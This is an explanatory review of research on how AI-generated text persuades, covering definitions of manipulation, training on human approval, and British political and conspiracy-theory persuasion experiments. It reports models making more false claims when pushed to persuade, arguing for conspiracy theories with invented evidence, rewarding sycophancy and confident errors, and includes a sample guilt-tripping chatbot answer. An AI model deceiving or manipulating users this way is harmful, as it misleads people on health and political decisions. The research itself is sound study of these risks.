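# How AI-generated text persuades without engaging critical reasoning, and how the harm can be reduced

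## What it means to persuade without engaging reasoning

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and write text in response to requests. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people consult about health, money, politics and private decisions. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which language models shifted people's views on conspiracy theories, politics, factual questions and charity, in some cases for weeks.

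Readers may accept a claim because they have weighed the evidence in a text and found it good. They may also accept it because it sounds confident, because the text flatters them, or because rejecting it would feel shameful. People disagree about which of these explains the influence of AI-generated text, and part of the disagreement is about what words mean.

### Forms of influence

Influence is anything that shapes what a person believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, divides it into coercion and persuasion. Coercion uses an incentive the person cannot resist, such as a threat of violence. Persuasion influences a belief or action in a way the person could in principle resist, and it can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts,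 sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

Suppose a parent who has just moved into a house with a gas boiler asks a chatbot whether to buy a carbon monoxide alarm. One answer might run:

> Yes. A faulty boiler can give off carbon monoxide, which you cannot see or smell and which can kill. An alarm is cheap and gives you time to get out. If the house already has a working one in the right place, you don't need another.

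Another might run:

> Yes, you should buy one tonight. Any parent who cared would have one by now, and nine in ten of your neighbours do. Stock is running out. Don't second-guess this, because you would never forgive yourself.

Both versions give the same advice. In the first, every sentence gives the parent something to check, and the last one states when the advice would not apply. The second relies on guilt, urgency and a figure about the neighbours that the chatbot has no way of knowing. If the figure is false, the answer is also deceptive. A landlord who threatened violence against tenants without alarms would be coercing them.

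Both answers leave the family with an alarm, so any harm in the second lies in how it persuaded the parent. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm, as opposed to outcome harm, which results from the belief or action itself. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as when good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Real texts also mix persuasion that engages reasoning with persuasion that doesn't. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. It therefore makes more sense to classify the parts of a text than the whole text.

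Researchers use "persuasion" in different senses, which makes findings harder to compare. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use the word only for offering reasons. When the word is used more broadly, a finding that a model is "persuasive" means only that it influenced people.

### Bypassing reason and countering it

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012), a paper on medical ethics, distinguishes two ways of influencing people without argument. Reason-bypassing influence works around a person's reasoning and often goes unnoticed. Framing is the usual example: a surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may win more consent than one who says that 10% die, though both statements give the same fact. Reason-countering influence, such as the guilt in the second alarm answer, works against a person's reasoning through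 emotion, desire or social pressure, and the person is often well aware of it.

The same tactic, such as appealing to a social norm, can fall on either side of the distinction. In Blumenthal-Barby's examples, someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may buckle up without noticing why, while an employee whose boss has announced a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers plainly feels the pressure. Blumenthal-Barby wanted to replace the word "manipulation" with "nonargumentative influence", because the standard definition of manipulation in bioethics covered a professor offering extra credit for attending a lecture and a spouse paying compliments after a bad day. Whether an influence is acceptable should then depend on further questions, such as whether it blocks the person's options and how the person would feel on learning of it. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt the distinction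 but class both kinds of influence as manipulation, which restores the moral connotation that Blumenthal-Barby had tried to remove.

A harder problem with "bypassing" is how literally to take the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that, taken literally, it fits little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, whose powers popular accounts exaggerate. Nagging and emotional blackmail would not qualify. If the word covers every non-rational influence, it includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. One can widen "reason" to include fitting emotions, but then someone has to say which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the original question.

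Some philosophers have concluded that manipulation need not bypass reasoning. According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit their target's capacity to reason. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone falsely tells their partner that a mother is coming to visit, and the partner cleans the house, reasoning well from a false premise. Language models can supply false premises in quantity, and a reader who thinks hard about an invented statistic may only become more confident in a false belief.

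### Must manipulation be hidden, or intended?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They argue that people are influenced all the time and cope by taking the influence into account when they make decisions, which they cannot do when it is hidden. The view that manipulation is hidden remains common in AI research. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that measures manipulative behaviour in chatbots, defines manipulation as covert, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which describes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, says only that it is often covert.

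Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In one counterexample, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The tactic is obvious, but the daughter still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman playing on a customer's vanity would stop manipulating the moment the customer saw through it, even though the salesman had done nothing differently. Whether an act counted as manipulation would then depend on how alert the victim was, and governments would be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining the perpetrators.

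Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they treat attempted concealment as central to manipulation and would say that the salesman tried to manipulate and failed. Their answer works less well for the father, who succeeds without concealing anything.

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" suggested someone lazy, whereas the typical manipulator is a schemer. On the hidden-influence view, a notice telling users exactly how a chatbot is trying to sway them would go a long way towards ending the manipulation, but on Klenk's view a chatbot that guilt-trips users would still be manipulating them despite the notice.

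Both accounts require someone with an aim, but a language model may have no intentions at all. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes an algorithm that steers people who fear an insurrection towards alarming videos and gun advertisements. The viewers seem to have been manipulated, although the engineer meant only to match people with things that already interested them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that such cases are manipulation, or call them manipulation in a looser sense. One can also say that the fault is a lack of concern for how the influence works, either in the system or in a designer who took too little care.

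El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining manipulative *outputs* as those likely to convince people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. An observer can apply this definition without knowing whether the model had an aim or what it was, which is a large advantage for research on chatbots. The drawback is that tricks become harder to distinguish from honest mistakes, because a confident error misrepresents information too. Some would accept this drawback. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards for both deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

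### Two routes to a changed mind

Philosophers can say what would count as engaging someone's reasoning, but finding out whether it happened requires psychology. The most influential tool for this is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who take the central route examine those arguments and accept or reject the conclusion accordingly, while people who take the peripheral route respond to cues that have no bearing on the merits, such as an attractive or authoritative source. Which route people take depends on whether they are motivated and able to think about the message.

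Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every student heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final examination. The researchers varied three things:

- **What was at stake.** Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, and half that they would come in ten years, long after they had left.
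- **The source.** The report came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a class at a local high school.
- **The arguments.** The strong version offered statistics, for example that examinations had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version offered opinions and anecdotes, among them a friend of the author who had taken such an examination and now had a prestigious job.

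The quality of the arguments most influenced students who might have to sit the examination, while the expertise of the source most influenced the others. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that used sports celebrities instead of the Princeton professor.

This design has become the standard test. If weak arguments persuade as well as strong ones, the readers are not weighing them. Both recordings contained eight arguments, so the number of arguments could not explain a difference in persuasion. Chaiken (1980) had earlier varied the number and found that involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them. By the same reasoning, a long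 chatbot answer with many claims might impress a reader who has not examined any of them.

The test's central weakness is how it defines a strong argument. Petty and Cacioppo call arguments strong if people who think about them have mostly favourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this makes it true by definition that careful readers find strong arguments more persuasive. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) responded to this objection by assessing 18 of the original arguments against an independent checklist of critical questions. The weak arguments did badly on 25% of the questions and the strong ones on 3%, so the labels reflect real quality fairly well.

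A second objection, which this does not answer, is that people who prefer the "strong" version may simply like higher starting salaries, without having judged whether an examination would produce them. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguished how probable an argument makes an outcome from how desirable the outcome is. Participants noticed a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability.

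To get good evidence that readers did not engage their reasoning, researchers would randomly assign them a text with strong or weak arguments, keeping the length and number of claims equal. They would confirm that people can tell the two versions apart when asked, as the Missouri students could when they rated the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5. Both versions would then have to shift belief equally, in a sample large enough to rule out an important difference. The evidence would be stronger if an irrelevant cue, such as a more assured tone, also moved people while the arguments stayed the same. Emotional wording is weak evidence by itself, and so is the fact that people changed their minds.

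Even then, a result showing that people relied on a cue does not prove that they were manipulated. Nobody has time to examine every message, and a patient who trusts a competent doctor is using a sensible shortcut. The opposite result is ambiguous too, because a fabricated statistic works as a strong argument on someone who cannot check it. To detect this, an experiment has to vary truth separately from apparent strength. The test can also miss guilt and pressure, since a person may weigh the arguments, find them poor and give in anyway.

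### Training on human approval

The people who help to train language models are readers as well, with the same limits. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second program, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, *r*. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

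P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a 1-point lead for A predicts that 73% of raters will choose A, and a 2-point lead predicts 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose two answers to a question about the dose of a medicine differ only in that A gives the right figure and B a wrong one. If 88 raters in 100 spot the mistake and choose A, the scores fitted to their choices put A about 2 points ahead, and training pushes the model away from answers like B. If no rater can spot it, the choices split 50 to 50, the scores are equal, and training does not discourage the error. If raters still can't spot the mistake but 62 in 100 prefer B because it sounds more certain, B scores about 0.5 points higher and training favours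 the wrong answer, without anyone having to intend it.

The example simplifies what happens in practice. A reward model also generalises from comparisons in which raters did catch mistakes, and developers can bring in experts or, for mathematics and code, automatic checks. The problem is worst where answers are hard to check, and in those cases the user is usually no better able to spot mistakes than the rater. Training on approval can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of what is correct.

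### Measuring a change of mind

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers ask participants how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each participant to talk to a persuasive model or join a control group, and ask everyone the question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their later answers differ by too much to be luck, the conversation caused the difference.

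The interpretation of the effect depends on what the control group did. In the study by Moore and colleagues, control participants chatted about a topic unrelated to the statement they rated. For example, they might rate the statement that social media are making people stupid but chat about whether dogs are better than cats. This comparison measures everything that a conversation on the topic contributes, including information. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group one-sided information cards, so their comparison comes closer to isolating what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

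Neither design shows how a belief changed, a limitation that Moore and colleagues stress. They asked participants to report their belief after every message from OpenAI's GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted early and then drifted part of the way back. They also scored the model's messages for logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both among 32 of their own participants and in 750 earlier dialogues. This is suggestive, but the appeals were not randomly assigned, and a model might appeal to authority more when a conversation is already going badly. To show that a feature caused the persuasion, researchers have to assign that feature at random.

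Studies report their effects in three main units. The simplest is the percentage point, which can measure a change in average agreement or in the share of people who do something. If average agreement on a 100-point scale is 50 in the control group and 55 in the treated group, the effect is 5 points. That could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that a tenth of the people moved by 50. If the share of people willing to sign a petition rises from 40% to 45%, the effect is also 5 percentage points, but here it means that 5 more people in every 100 are willing to sign.

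Standard deviations express an effect relative to how much people's answers vary, which allows comparison between studies with different scales. A shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations in a group whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.5 in a group where it is 10.

Odds ratios apply to yes-or-no outcomes. The odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no. A rise from 40% to 50% takes the odds from 0.67 to 1, an odds ratio of 1.5. The same ratio raises a share of 4% to only about 5.9%. Without the starting share, readers can infer little from an odds ratio about how many people changed their minds.

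## Political persuasion experiments in Britain: more claims than a reader can check

Some of the largest experiments on AI persuasion took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in conversations with British adults. They published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The three experiments involved 42,357 different people, but the paper reports 76,977 participants because it counts some people more than once.

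Participants rated their agreement with three statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions, relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

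The researchers randomly varied the model, any extra training it had, its instructions, and whether it was given information about the participant. Some participants read a message instead of having a conversation.

### What made the models more persuasive

A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States, but their experiments were smaller.

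The advantage of conversation over reading a message may be brief. At first, the effect of talking to GPT-4o was 8.8 points and the effect of reading its message was 6.1, but a month later they were 3.2 and 3.0. Opinions that people have thought through tend to last longer, so the loss of this advantage is weak evidence, from one model and ten issues, that the extra persuasion involved less thought.

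The largest gain came from post-training, which means any adjustment of a model after it has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model that predicted how far a reply would change the participant's opinion, rather than how much people would like it. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 5.9 points to 9.0, the paper's headline gain of 51%. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

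The 51% is a best case. The same method added 2.1 points to the largest Llama model, and only 0.6 on average to models that OpenAI and xAI had already post-trained. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 persuasive conversations made no significant difference.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. Among the developers' own finished models, the researchers could not detect a reliable relationship. Two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed its post-training.

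Personalisation mattered least. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average and always less than 1. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailored messages. For single conversations about policy, the fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them looks overstated.

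The wording of the model's instructions had a larger effect. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or by 27%. Two strategies did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views. The third experiment, which used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, gave these results:

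| Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Basic prompt | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
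| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

The ranking applies to these strategies when language models use them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may find AI less empathic than a human, which would put storytelling and listening at a disadvantage.

### What the number of claims explains

The middle column of the table shows information density, the researchers' term for the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.87).

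On average, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, which are combinations such as GPT-4.5 with the storytelling prompt. Among the developers' finished models, it accounted for 75%. These percentages describe differences between combinations, so they don't show why one person changed their mind and another did not.

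The researchers randomly assigned a prompt to each conversation, so the prompt asking for facts did cause the models to make more claims and to be more persuasive. But the experiment cannot establish that the additional claims caused the additional persuasion, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims while holding everything else constant. A model that concentrates on evidence may also write at greater length or sound more like an expert.

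In the table, models prompted to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with the basic prompt, but persuaded slightly less. Evidently the kind of claim matters too. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

A more direct test is to remove the facts from the model's arguments. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants chatted with a model that argued for one of the candidates. They knew it would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

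*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports on 2,306 Americans choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. A conversation with a chatbot moved their support by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, people who had favoured a different candidate from the one the chatbot supported moved by roughly 10 points, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

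Some of the Canadian chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. Ordinary conversations in favour of Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, raised the share of participants who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, while conversations without facts raised it by 2.5. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that facts, or something that comes with them, account for part of the effect. But the ban on facts made no significant difference to how people said they would vote when the chatbot argued for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

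### More claims, more of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of the professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

Accuracy fell under several of the conditions that increased persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on both the British study and the election study, told Science News that a model that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones.

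To see what this means for a listener, compare an average conversation with the most persuasive kind. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that ought to persuade best, given the model, training, prompt and personalisation. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, while conversations in general contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying the averages gives a rough count:

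- average conversation: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9 false claims and 4.7 accurate ones;
- most persuasive conversations: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 false claims and 15.8 accurate ones.

The listener in the second case hears more than three times as many accurate claims and more than seven times as many false ones. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking them all takes 45 minutes, five times as long as the average conversation. Spot checks don't offer much protection either, because someone who checks three of the claims at random has about a one in three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of finding nothing wrong.

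Models do not have to be less accurate to be persuasive. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by almost 5 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

It is also unclear whether false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more informative result is that, across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. Other researchers have tested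 the reverse case, in work on conspiracy theories, by prompting a model to make only true claims.

Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stay factual, and most of what the chatbots said was accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai think AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

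The number of claims per message seems to be growing. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a newer model the British study's persuasion prompt and some of its political issues. That model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the British study. The change of model probably explains the increase, but nobody compared the two under the same conditions.

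### Debaters, canvassers and a slowed-down AI

If AI is persuasive because of how much it writes, an AI that can write no faster than a person should lose its advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. British participants chatted by text about one of ten policy questions, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the facts-and-evidence strategy that had worked best before. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

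The researchers recruited skilled human opponents from three groups. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions and had about eight hours of paid research time. The third group was professional canvassers, who had typically held some 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in these groups could win £1,000.

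| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and reading what it would have written in their place. They then made about 50% more claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average.

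The researchers then made the AI reply more slowly and briefly. It normally answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The slowed AI waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. It made around 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Participants talked to it for as many rounds as to the faster AI, so the number of rounds does not explain the change.

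This is the strongest causal evidence in either British study, because the researchers changed the AI's output directly. Participants' ratings fit the idea that information mattered most. When the AI was slow and brief, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the AI seemed more human to them.

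Still, the constraint changed speed, length and number of claims all at once. The researchers' figures imply that the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, so they were as persuasive as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims statistically explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. But something else about the debaters' claims, or the words around them, must have helped them persuade.

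In a final experiment, eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

This result is harder to attribute to facts. The AI was instructed to describe concretely what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about. These included emotional activation, anticipated regret and escalating commitment, which are closer to pressure than to evidence. However, people who have just given money may rate their partner highly on everything. The earlier paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied petitions and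 donations with 14,779 British adults. Hackenburg and colleagues, summarizing it in the debater study, report that information-dense conversations were less effective at producing action, so what changes people's opinions may not be what gets them to donate.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

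### Whether this is rational persuasion

There are good reasons to call these conversations rational persuasion. The models were most persuasive when they argued from evidence and least persuasive when they appealed to listeners' values or drew out their views. Knowing personal details about listeners barely helped. People said they had learned something, and most of what the models told them was true. Hackenburg and colleagues connect the *Science* results to research on human campaigns, which finds that voters' views shift most when they receive information about candidates they know little about. On this view, the participants responded to new facts as citizens should.

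The opposite view rests on how fast the claims arrive. In the debater study the AI made 37 claims in about 14 minutes, or more than two a minute, and nobody can check claims that fast. The number of claims may then itself act as a cue, as Petty and colleagues suspected of the number of arguments in a message. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one of three explanations that their data cannot separate. The other two are that each claim adds a little weight, and that a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument a particular listener finds convincing. In both of these, the listener could be thinking about the content.

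Trusting a source can be a sensible shortcut when readers cannot check its claims, but that trust should weaken as the source becomes less reliable. The evidence suggests that it does not. In the debater study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. These findings are correlational, but they are consistent with the *Science* results.

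A chatbot's case can also be one-sided even when every claim in it is true. The same models moved people towards Harris and towards Trump, and towards left-wing and right-wing policies, though the balance of evidence cannot favour both sides of a question. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle writes that the ideal of yielding to the better argument only works if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A jury hears barristers for both sides, but a participant who talks to a single chatbot instructed to win hears only one.

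Most plausibly, many participants did reason about what they heard, but from claims they had no way to check. By El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the false claims are manipulative regardless of how the listener processed them, and they do process harm even if the listener ends up supporting a good policy. A ban on persuasive conversations would also remove the accurate claims, which are a different case.

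Comparing strong arguments with weak ones could narrow the disagreement, but neither British study did this. Both also paid participants to hold a political conversation for several minutes, which people may seldom do by choice. An eight-week field experiment on hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use comes closer to ordinary conditions.

Advice to read critically will do little if readers cannot tell which claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on how the people who build and deploy the models train, prompt and oversee them. This seems feasible, since some Llama models became more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Vargiu and Nai want developers to disclose what they optimise their models for in post-training, and want limits on political outreach by AI. Capping the length and speed of replies would weaken AI persuasion too, as the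 debater study showed, but it would also hold back accurate information.

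## Conspiracy theories argued for and against by the same models

The British experiments could not show whether a false argument persuades as well as a true one, because the models mixed true and false claims about policies on which reasonable people disagree. Conspiracy theories allow a clearer comparison, since most are false and a model can argue either for or against the same theory.

### Talking people out of a theory

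Many psychologists doubted that evidence could do much against conspiracy theories. A popular explanation was that people believe them to meet a need, such as feeling in control or unique, which facts don't address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons.

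The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo read each description and tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded after two months. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Belief did not fall significantly among the few participants who had named a real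 conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand took the lasting change as a sign that participants had thought the arguments through. Nautilus quotes a sceptic, Oktar, who argues that information alone should not have a large and robust effect on a belief that serves a function. The results count against a strong version of that view, though the most committed believers may never agree to talk to a chatbot. The conversations also contained both arguments and social cues, so this study could not show which changed people's minds.

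### Removing the evidence

To find out, the same three researchers used *Just the facts* (2025) to test eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people. The effect survived when they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, and when they asked participants to debate the AI. It also survived when the AI was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when they told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

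This shows that a case against a conspiracy theory needs something that looks like evidence, but not that the evidence has to be true. Other results also suggest that reasoning played a part. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking changed their minds more, and those who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, though people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds.

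Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues, reports an experiment with 955 people in which the dialogues reduced these beliefs even when people took the AI for a human.

### The same models on both sides

The 2024 paper left open whether AI would be as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100. This meant that belief could rise or fall. It also avoided comparing believers with sceptics, who differ in many other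 ways.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory, which the paper calls "bunking", or against it ("debunking"). In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence on either side. There was no control group, because in earlier studies people who chatted about something else had barely changed their beliefs. In a check of the theories, 91% were rated false and 2% true.

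The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o retrained to comply with almost any request. The second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to be truthful. The fourth used four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The table leaves out one of them, GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
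|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the effects of arguing for and against a conspiracy theory were too similar to tell apart. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since GPT-4o with those safeguards tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. A higher share of false claims did not obviously make a model more persuasive, since Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini did with less than half the share.

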